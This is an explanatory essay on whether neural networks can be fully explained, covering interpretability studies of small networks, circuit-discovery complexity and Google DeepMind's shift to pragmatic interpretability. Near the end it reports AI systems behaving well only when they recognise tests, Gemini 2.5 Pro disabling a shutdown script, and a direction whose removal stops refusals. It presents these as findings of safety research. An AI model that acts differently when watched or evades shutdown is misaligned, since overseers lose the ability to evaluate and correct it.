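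Comparing how much variance each formula explains could not have settled this, because a formula can explain most of the variance even when it describes the wrong algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula accounts for 81% of the variance in artificial scores that follow the pizza formula exactly, and that the pizza formula does equally well on artificial clock scores.

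In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim a "full mechanistic interpretation" of a simpler network without attention. They found that the neurons' preferred directions at each frequency are spread almost evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel. This helps with the problem that Yip and colleagues had left open. He, Wang and colleagues also explain how training produces the pattern. Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on how strong and how well aligned each happens to be at the start.

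But most of the theory covers neurons that square their input, while the experiments use ReLU. With squaring neurons, the combined score has a peak at the right answer, a + b, and two false peaks half as high, at 2a and 2b. So even in the simplified case, the network only approximates the rule it has learned.

No part of these networks has resisted every attempt to explain it, which counts against claims (a) and (b), that the explanation is missing or beyond human reach. But it took several groups about three years to get this far with a task that has only a few thousand possible inputs, and their results may not carry over to large models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes a 2026 study which found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by reusing the base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary addition.

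### Mechanistic estimates and surprise accounting

It is hard to say when an explanation of a network is complete. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, has proposed a strict test. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it has not fully understood the next largest one it has studied closely, which has 432.

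For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which is one deduced from the network's weights and structure without running it on sampled inputs. A very crude estimate uses only the number of possible answers. If a network chooses among ten answers, we might estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights.

The usual way to measure accuracy is to run the network on random inputs and count the right answers. If the true accuracy is 95.3%, the typical error of this method with N inputs is

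√(0.953 × 0.047 ÷ N),

which is about 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 inputs. Sampling is a natural benchmark because it requires no understanding of the network. ARC asks whether a mechanistic estimate can get as close to the true accuracy with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC adds random noise to the weights to make many variants of the network, and averages the squared error over all of them.

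Its second and stricter measure is surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise within the explanation + surprise that remains once the explanation is given.

If an explanation relies on a fact that had a 1 in 2 chance of being true, that fact counts as one bit, and a fact with a 1 in 2,048 chance counts as 11 bits. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and someone tries to explain its accuracy by listing 1,000 inputs on which it was right. If the network had been guessing, each result would have had a 50% chance, so the list counts as 1,000 bits. A better explanation derives all these results from a few facts about the weights. A two-part description of a string involves the same trade-off.

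ARC calls an understanding full if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Training searches for weights that work well, so we should expect some lucky-looking facts about them. But if an explanation relies on many more coincidences than training had to bring about, it probably leaves out a simpler reason for the network's success.

### The 10-parameter network

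ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers, one at a time, and have to find the position of the second-largest. The smallest of these networks reads only two numbers, so it has to find the position of the smaller one.

This network has two neurons. At each step, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the new number and both neurons' previous activations, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. After the second number, the network uses the two activations to compute a score for each position. It has ten weights: two for the new number, four for the previous activations and four for the scores.

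ARC also built an ideal version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. For inputs x and then y, the first neuron ends up with y − x and the second with x − y, with any negative value replaced by zero. For 3 and 5, the activations are 2 and 0. The first position scores 2 and the second −2, so the network correctly picks the 3. It is right for every pair of different numbers.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but slightly different sizes, and it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. To explain why mistakes are so rare, we can draw each pair as a point in a plane. Lines from the origin divide the plane into six wedges, and within each wedge the difference between the two scores is ax − by, where a and b are fixed positive numbers.

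Four of the wedges lie on one side of the line x = y. In these, the network is always right if the correct one of a and b is larger, and ARC checked that it is. The other two wedges contain the line x = y, where the right answer changes. There the network is reliable only if a and b are almost equal, which they are, to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

The network is wrong only for points between the line x = y and the slightly tilted line ax = by. These points form two wedges, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 radians, for a total of about 1/2,048 radians. The random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, and a full turn is 2π radians, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000. This is very close to what ARC measured. The estimate took only a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to be as accurate.

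The surprise within the explanation comes from three sets of checks.

| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of a and b is larger in each of 4 wedges | 4 bits |
| That a and b agree to 1 part in 2,048 in each of 2 wedges | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

The calculation is essentially exact, so the explanation leaves almost no surprise. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, because training probably had to make a and b nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

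But that understanding came from checking the wedges one by one. The number of such regions grows exponentially with the number of steps a network takes, so the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, and training can't have used more bits of optimisation than that.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries between the network's parts to avoid checking every region separately. The resulting estimates of the network's accuracy were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, but it learned enough to hand-build an improved version that is right 99.99% of the time.

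The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions to check, even with symmetries, so ARC looked for features instead and found that five of the neurons form a small circuit that depends very little on the other eleven. If we round the weights of these five neurons to 1, −1 or 0, we can follow the circuit's calculations by hand. The table shows what happens when the network reads 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4.

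| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum, and neuron 7 holds the amount by which it falls short. Neurons 6 and 1 work like neuron 7, except that neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest one and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that.

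In the last row, neuron 7 is at 1 because the 4 is less than the 5. Neuron 1, which leaves out the 5, is at 0, so no other number is larger than 4. Together, these values show that 5 is the largest number and 4 the second-largest. ARC extended this idea in a hand-built network that calculates the largest number ten times, leaving out a different position each time. The network is right 99% of the time but needs 22 neurons.

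The analysis stopped there for several reasons. Most of the other eleven neurons have many strong connections, so nobody can study them a few at a time. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one. Rounding the weights also introduces errors, which ARC had no way to track and which get larger for the more complicated neurons.

This can fairly be called a failure, even though we now know what five neurons do and have a good idea of how a network could solve the task. The trained network is wrong nearly 5% of the time, and this account doesn't explain why that figure isn't 1% or 20%. ARC says it would consider matching sampling on this network a major research breakthrough.

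### Has anyone met the challenge?

ARC turned this into a public challenge, asking for a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy mechanistically and at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

Several readers of the announcement tried to explain the network. One found that a simple formula closely describes the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The reader added that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

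Another reader replaced every number except the two largest with zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron made the network much worse, so it seems to need nearly all of them. The same reader found that the network's activations move along a spiral as it processes the list, and that their angle indicates a position. A shift about a quarter as large distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does.

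Someone then asked whether this could become an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deriving the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. The reader replied with a method that first records which neurons are active at each step. With those fixed, every step is linear, so all the steps combine into a single linear calculation. But the method did not produce the estimate, and the reader wasn't sure it was what ARC had asked for.

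Jacob Hilton of ARC gave a talk on these networks, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), on 31 August 2026. In the abstract, he describes estimates that match sampling as a "practical intermediate target" on the way to complete understanding, but one that can be surprisingly difficult to achieve. He does not mention a solution for the 432-parameter network there, and nobody seems to have published one.

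### Large random networks

ARC has done better with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study networks made of ordinary layers of neurons with random weights. They try to estimate a given network's average output over random inputs.

A single neuron shows how an average output can be calculated without sampling. Suppose the neuron replaces negative inputs with zero, and its inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which takes only a short calculation to find. Estimating that average to within about 0.001 by sampling would take about 340,000 inputs.

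The calculation gets harder with more layers. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input still roughly follows a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore track the averages, the variances and the correlations between neurons from layer to layer. For more precision, they add numbers that describe how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Statisticians call all of these quantities cumulants.

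They tested the method on networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), their best versions were about 1,000 times as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, measured by squared error. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as accurate. With eight, the versions that included fourth-order cumulants were less accurate than sampling, although the theory predicts that they would again be more accurate in wider networks.

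The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it had a typical error below 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. That many samples would probably not have included a single such event. This matters for safety because a network might do something disastrous so rarely that no test would catch it.

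One of the four-layer networks has more than 300,000 weights, far more than the 432 parameters of the network that ARC can't explain. Random weights, like most long strings, have no short description, but we often don't need one to predict an average, because the weights are independent and their individual effects largely cancel. Training adjusts the weights to work together, so they are no longer independent.

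Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights. They suspect that a method for trained networks would need to treat the weights as partly structured and partly random, and would need a record of the training to tell which is which. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep networks, or on narrow ones when the estimate has to be very precise. They also measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, although their current program spends most of its running time on a small fraction of these.

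They still conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any other method of estimation if it has a record of how training produced the weights. If they are right, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play each other. The result for random networks is encouraging, but it doesn't test the difficult part of the conjecture, which is about structure that training creates.

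### A network that never learned the rule

A small network may also be hard to explain because researchers are looking for something it doesn't contain. In February 2023 the AI researcher Stephen Casper published two trained networks as puzzles. He had labelled each network's training data by a secret rule, and solvers had to recover the rule and explain how the network worked.

The second network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. When plotted, its outputs for all 12,769 pairs form black and white areas with curved edges, and they match Casper's rule on 98.6% of the pairs. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn studied the network and did not find the rule, but argued that the network had never learned it.

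The researchers first replaced each attention head's weighting of the inputs with its average, and the simplified network gave the same answer as the original for 92.9% of the pairs. They then found that it relies mainly on two sums. For each sum, the network looks up one value for the first number and another for the second, and adds them. It answers 1 only if both sums are above certain thresholds.

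To test this, they replaced activations with others that should make no difference if their account was right. For example, they exchanged values on the same side of a threshold. The original network's performance stayed at about 94%.

They found no formula behind the values the network looks up. The values seemed to be a compressed record of the training examples, which the network used to fill in the pairs it had not seen. If so, nobody could read Casper's rule directly from the weights, because the weights contain only an approximation of the picture the rule produces.

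This is better evidence than a failed search alone, which may have missed a rule that was there. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn described another mechanism that produces most of the network's answers, which leaves much less for a hidden rule to explain.

Their concession is a limited version of claim (a), that there is no explanation. They give most of an explanation for the network's behaviour, but deny that the explanation involves Casper's rule, much as physicists came to deny that a flying arrow needs a force to keep it moving. In both cases, people could drop the question because they had found a better account of what was happening.

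Casper accepted the solution with the caveat that the rule was still missing. He pointed out that this weakens the common hope that interpretability could teach people new facts about the world through the study of networks that predict it well. He would also have liked to know why the network makes mistakes only near the curved edges in the picture.

Another researcher later studied the same network and argued that it contains a more orderly algorithm than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had thought. In each row of the picture, the colour changes at most twice. Some neurons colour a whole row, and others colour it from the left or from the right up to a certain point. Four of the 1,024 neurons, chosen for the purpose, were enough to match the network's answer for 98.7% of the pairs. The researcher also found one useful attention head. When the researcher replaced the other seven with their averages,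 the network still agreed with the original on 97.1% of the pairs.

This doesn't show that the network had learned Casper's rule after all, because it still seems to match patterns to find the points where the colour changes. But Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected to find nothing interesting in the attention heads and had mostly studied the network with all eight replaced by their averages, so they had much less evidence about the heads than the good evidence they had about the parts they examined.

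## What reasons are there to think that large networks cannot be explained?

Researchers took years to explain networks that do clock arithmetic, and they still cannot account for a network with 432 parameters. This slow progress is mainly evidence for claim (c), that present methods will not find an explanation. Someone who thinks large networks have no explanation (claim (a)), or none within human reach (claim (b)), needs a more general argument.

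### Size

The simplest argument is that large networks are too big to reduce to a short explanation. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for the website AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or one paragraph. They doubt that anyone could compress a model's behaviour that far, because if it were possible, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could detect a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved "ages ago". A summary might capture the main patterns in a model's behaviour, but it would leave out rare cases, where many of the risks lie.

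Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that no paragraph could replace the weights, but an explanation doesn't have to replace what it explains. One sentence can explain how a telephone directory works, even though nobody could shorten the directory to a sentence. Similarly, a person might understand how a language model looks up the capital of a country without knowing every capital it has stored.

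An explanation can also answer one question at a time and include only the detail its purpose requires. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, quote a saying that we can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". They add that an explanation at the highest precision would include a lot of noise.

Some questions about large models do have short answers. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. In one test, they gave a model two prompts with different answers, copied the outputs of a few attention heads from one run into the other, and checked whether the model switched to the other answer. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters recalled a country's capital, copying two heads was enough to switch its answer more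 than 90% of the time, and no single head was enough. Two related models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, both needed three heads, so the larger of the two did not require a longer explanation.

The team also tested what makes models refuse harmful requests. Five of the models refused 65% to 91% of such requests. After the researchers removed a single direction from each model's activations, they refused at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests.

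These answers show which heads carry the capital and what refusal depends on, but they don't explain how the model retrieves the capital or recognises a harmful request. Researchers can ask those questions next, and the answers may be short too. But some individual decisions may have no short explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare them to a driver's choice between two parking spots, which can depend on countless small influences.

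Answering one question at a time works less well if the question is about every possible input. To show that a model will never help anyone make a poison, we would have to consider all the unusual requests that might get past its refusals. If each of a million cases had its own one-minute explanation, a person reading eight hours a day would need almost six years to read them all, and might still not know what the model would do in the next case. The size of a network is therefore a fairly strong reason to doubt that one person could hold a complete account of it in mind. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a team could share such an account and leave part of it to computers, and it does not show that questions about particular behaviours cannot be answered.

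Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should still try to understand networks, but by studying patterns across many neurons, just as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule of air. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanistic explanation does not have to start with the smallest parts. Biologists describe mechanisms in cells, organs and ecosystems, and none of these levels is the only real one. If so, the comparison with the weather is a reason to look for mechanisms made of larger parts rather than to give up on mechanisms.

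It might also help to study a small model in place of a large one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models solve a task by the same method, without first identifying the method. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task. If one model's activations resemble the other model's about as closely as they resemble those of its own variants, Sun and Toneva conclude that the two models share a method. They first tried this on models with known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Models that sorted the list in different ways scored an average of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with models that counted.

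They then used the sentences about Mary and John from the research on GPT-2 small. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters matched one with 160 million, which suggests that explaining how the small model handles these sentences would also explain how the large one does. But this can work only for tasks the small model can do, and only if someone already knows which parts of each model matter.

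### The difficulty of finding circuits

Even a short explanation may take too long to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how much computation it takes to find circuits in networks made of ordinary layers of neurons. One task it analyzes is to take a network, one input and a number u, and find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output for this input as the whole network, or report that there is none.

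They prove that this problem is NP-complete. We can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no known method is certain to find one in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, because it would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that seem hard. Trying every set of neurons is hopeless, since even 100 neurons form about 10³⁰ different sets.

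Usually we want a circuit that matches the network on all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding such a circuit belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit can be hard, because the circuit may fail on an input nobody has tried.

The first problem remains hard for networks with few layers. If the usual beliefs about hard problems are right, no fast method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, and none can guarantee a circuit within an arbitrarily small percentage of the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of method that may occasionally fail or run slowly. These results don't by themselves exclude a fast method whose circuits are never more than, for example, ten times the smallest size.

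It is easy to solve the more modest problem of finding a circuit that gives the right output and identifying just one neuron in it whose removal would make the output wrong. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and gives a different output if we remove them all. If we put the neurons in a row and remove them from the left, at some point removing one more must change the output from right to wrong. We can find such a point in about ten runs by repeatedly halving the part of the row that contains one.

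The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automatic method, which removes one component at a time, is suited to this easier problem. That would help explain why the circuits it finds are often larger than necessary or fail on other inputs.

All these proofs concern the worst case, and training a network is also hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron. It is NP-complete to decide whether any weights would make this network classify a given set of examples correctly. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, showed that training a two-layer network can be hard even if each input has only two numbers. Engineers can still train networks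 with billions of parameters because they need good weights rather than the best ones, and their data are rarely as difficult as the examples in the proofs.

Interpretability researchers may be able to settle for good circuits in the same way. But it is harder to tell whether a circuit is good than whether training has worked, which an engineer can measure fairly directly. A circuit that has passed every test so far may fail on the next input. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes their circuits easy to find, though they think the evidence so far is against it.

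The results of He, Wu and colleagues are more encouraging. They tested 223 claims that a task needs no more than a certain number of attention heads, and confirmed 220. To confirm a claim, the team only had to find one set of heads that worked, out of as many as 10²⁶ in some cases. Showing that no smaller set would do took much more computation, because it meant testing every smaller set. Testing all the pairs of heads in one model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. The team also studied only three fairly simple tasks, and models have far fewer heads than neurons.

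A similar result applies to shrinking a whole network. According to *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), minimizing the number of neurons in a network with two hidden layers is NP-hard even if the input is a single number.

None of this supports claim (a), since every network has a smallest circuit that performs the task, even if that circuit is the whole network. The theorems support a version of claim (c) that also covers future methods, because they rule out any fast method that works for every network. They leave open whether a fast method could work for the networks people actually train. Finding the smallest circuit would also not be enough to explain a network, because someone would still have to work out what the circuit does. It may not be necessary either, since understanding a slightly larger circuit could be enough.

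### Many explanations for one network

Researchers can also find too many explanations. Suppose a network must compute exclusive or, which means answering 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. Four neurons each detect one situation. The network adds the activations of "either", "only A" and "only B", subtracts "both", and answers 1 if the total is at least 1.

| A | B | Either | Both | Only A | Only B | Total | Answer |
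|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neurons "either" and "both" together give the right answer on every input, and so do "only A" and "only B". The two pairs use different methods. The first counts the case in which both inputs are 1 and then subtracts it, while the second never counts it. Six of the 16 possible sets of neurons give the right answers.

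Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in small trained networks, where incompatible explanations could pass the same tests. For one network that computes exclusive or, they found 85 circuits that reproduce its behaviour perfectly. They also started from possible algorithms and looked for activations that match the algorithms' steps, which gave 159 perfect matches.

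The number of circuits may exaggerate the disagreement. All six circuits in the made-up network use one of two methods or both, and most of them just include spare neurons. But even two incompatible explanations show that passing the test does not prove an explanation right.

Different networks can also do the same task with different circuits. He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to read a list one item at a time and output whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then copied the activations of some of a network's six hidden neurons from its run on one list to its run on another, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. The smallest set of neurons that changed the answer correctly more than 90% of the time had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

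Some of this variation comes from the 90% threshold. If a network's best pair of neurons succeeds 90.1% of the time, its circuit has two neurons, but at 89.9% it has at least three. As one network trained, its best set of three neurons passed the threshold, so its circuit shrank from four neurons to three while its accuracy hardly changed. Sampling also adds errors. When the team estimated success rates in language models from 100 prompts, a common kind of test, claims that were false by half a percentage point were accepted 38% of the time.

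Stricter tests can rule out some of the competing explanations. He, Wu and colleagues built two systems, one with loops and one a simple chain, that always have the same probability of giving each output. No experiment that compares only these outputs can distinguish them. A researcher who also recorded one internal component would have odds of 20 to 1 for the right system after about 17 trials.

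Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose such a standard. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the final answers is not enough. By this standard, an explanation that mentioned only one of the two methods in the made-up network would be incomplete, because the network uses both.

Non-uniqueness is no evidence for claim (a), because a network with many explanations can still be explained. It does mean that researchers should trust a circuit less if its only support is a test that many other circuits also pass.

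### Self-repair

The made-up network also shows how an experiment can mislead. If we remove any one of "either", "only A" and "only B", the network still gets everything right. If we remove "both", it gives the wrong answer when both inputs are 1. A researcher who removes one neuron at a time will conclude that "both" is the only neuron that matters. But if we remove "either" as well as "both", the network works again.

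Real models have similar redundancy. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found many independent groups of components doing exactly the same thing. They have also observed self-repair, in which other components take over the function of one that has been switched off. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that models often keep much of their behaviour even when researchers remove entire layers.

Suppose component X normally adds 6 points to the score of the right answer and component Y adds nothing. When a researcher switches X off, Y starts to add 5 points. The score then drops by only 1 point, so X seems to matter much less than it does. The researcher can correct this by holding Y at its original value while switching X off, so that the score drops by the full 6 points. But she has to know or guess that Y compensates for X.

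If she didn't suspect a particular head, she would have to test combinations of them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Adolfi and colleagues study the general problem of checking whether a network's output for one input stays the same whichever neurons we remove from the network, up to k at a time, choosing from a list of suspected ones. They show that this is about as hard as showing that no small circuit exists, but that it becomes manageable if the list is short. Twenty neurons have about a million combinations, which a computer can test one by one.

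Self-repair makes an experiment less likely to detect what a component does, so if a researcher switches off a component and nothing happens, that is only weak evidence that the component does nothing. Self-repair can also make a good explanation look bad, because the network may behave in a new way when someone intervenes to test the explanation. These are reasons to distrust certain experiments, so they support claim (c). They don't support claim (a), because self-repair is itself a behavior of the network that researchers can study.

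### Explanatory optimism

Hendrycks and Hiscott also object that researchers merely assume that AI systems reason by processes humans can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that this is an assumption and call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system in a suitable class, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the class or argue that the principle is true. They ask others to make it precise and then try to prove it, and say that a convincing case against even the weak version should lead researchers to reconsider their work.

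The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which a network needs for its computations but nobody can translate into human terms. A concept that is merely new to us doesn't count, since people might learn it with enough time, a good explanation and suitable tools.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is something in networks to explain. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities allow a shorter description. This is a good reason to reject claim (a) for abilities that carry over to new cases, though not for answers that a network has memorised. But people may not be able to understand the shorter description. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a compressed computer file is not obviously easier to understand than the original.

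They hope to answer claim (b) with an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, and perhaps minds above a certain level can likewise understand one another. But a person could simulate a model, for example by calculating its answers on paper, without understanding it.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

A different reason to expect explanations comes from mathematics. Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician, has suggested that if an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, less than a trillionth away from a whole number, and number theorists can explain why. Gowers's principle is informal because it doesn't define "outrageous coincidence" or "reason".

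In 2025 ARC proposed a precise version for reversible logic circuits. Such a circuit turns a string of bits into another string of the same length, and different inputs always give different outputs. If the strings have 30 bits, about a million of the possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, about one in 1,024 of these, or roughly a thousand, would give an output that also ends in ten zeros. The probability that none would is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰, so a circuit with no such case would be an outrageous coincidence.

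In general, the strings have 3n bits, and we look for inputs ending in n zeros whose outputs also end in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that receives a circuit together with a string of advice. The program has to meet two conditions:

- for every circuit with no such input, some advice makes the program accept the circuit, and this advice is not too long (its length grows only as a fixed power of the circuit's size);
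- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

The advice serves as the explanation. It does not have to be a proof, because the program may accept a few circuits that do have such an input. If the program had to reject every circuit that has such an input, the conjecture would imply that certain hard problems always have short proofs, which most computer scientists doubt.

The conjecture would be hard to refute. If NP-complete problems had fast solutions, the program could check each circuit without any advice, and the conjecture would be true. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP-complete problems have no fast solutions, which computer scientists have been trying to do since the 1970s.

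Random weights would also almost never give a neural network high accuracy. If a similar conjecture holds for networks, there should be a reason for their accuracy that a computer could check, which would count against claim (a). But ARC's conjecture is about one property of one kind of logic circuit, and it may not extend to trained networks. The conjecture is also only that the advice exists, not that anyone could find it in a reasonable time.

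The advice also doesn't have to make sense to a person. For a network with a trillion parameters, it could be trillions of numbers long, with no summary that anyone could follow. A computer might use it to confirm that the network will almost never do something disastrous, while the people who rely on the result still don't know why. Claim (a) would then be false of the network, but claim (b) could still be true.

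## Should interpretability researchers give up on complete understanding?

Nobody has proved that people can't understand a large network completely, so researchers have to decide whether to keep trying. In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up the aim of complete understanding, and within a week Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of that aim.

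### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains the decision. The team wants to help artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), turn out well. It had hoped that near-complete understanding of networks would help. It now picks a safety problem, works on it with as much understanding as the problem requires, and measures progress on a concrete task. It calls this pragmatic interpretability, as opposed to ambitious interpretability.

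The team was disappointed by how little the ambitious approach had achieved, both in its own work and in that of others. Sparse autoencoders still left a significant reconstruction error, which "shows no signs of going away". Self-repair made experiments hard to interpret. Newer models also write long stretches of intermediate text and use software tools, so there is more to explain than in older models.

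Neel Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve the autoencoders' reconstructions. The reconstruction error fell, but nobody knew how small it had to be or what a smaller error would let them do.

The team learned more once it tried to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one. This was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model, but they did well when researchers didn't know what to look for. For example, they revealed features that indicate whether a model has any information about the person or thing in a question. The team gave the method lower priority because it didn't seem useful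 enough to justify the field's investment in it.

The team's main example of useful work with little understanding comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested how often the model misbehaved and found that the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

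Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and subtracted its activations on a prompt that suggested a conversation with a real user. If the activations were (5, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 0), for example, the difference would be (4, 0, 1). Researchers call such a difference a steering vector. When the team subtracted this vector from the activations while the model was running, the model acted less as if it were in a test, and its rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

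Researchers didn't need to know how the model recognises a test. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, despite the work that had gone into them. But a steering vector may change more than researchers intend. If this one also contained something related to misbehaviour, it could have caused some of the 8% instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's team mentions this possibility but doubts it happened. The 8% alone isn't enough to rule it out, and a better account of what the vector does would help.

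In another case the team investigated a model's behaviour without looking inside it. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The model seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

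The team's decision rests mainly on claim (d), that looking further is not worth the effort, with some support from claim (c), that present methods will not find the explanation. The team doesn't assert (a) or (b), since it says it can't rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time and investment. It answers the question "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" with "Maybe?", and explains that it has given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on its actual goal. It calls ambitious work "one bet among several" and does not want that work to stop.

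This use of claim (d) depends on a deadline. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it especially values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years. Complete understanding in 2045 would be worth much less to the team than to someone who wants to understand networks for their own sake, so the two could agree about every fact and still decide differently about whether to pursue it.

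### A two-week limit

The team also aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea shows promise, and to drop it if it doesn't. Researchers set the period in advance and pause every few days to review what they have found. If the period ends without a solid result and they want to continue, they should set a new limit, and do so only once.

A solid result means success on a proxy task, which is a test on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet. For example, if the goal is to discover hidden aims in future systems, one group can train a model to have a secret aim, and another group that doesn't know it can try to find it. A proxy task can also test a simple prediction, such as that removing a certain direction from the activations will stop a model from refusing requests. But a poor proxy can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only to open admissions like "I should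 lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss real deception.

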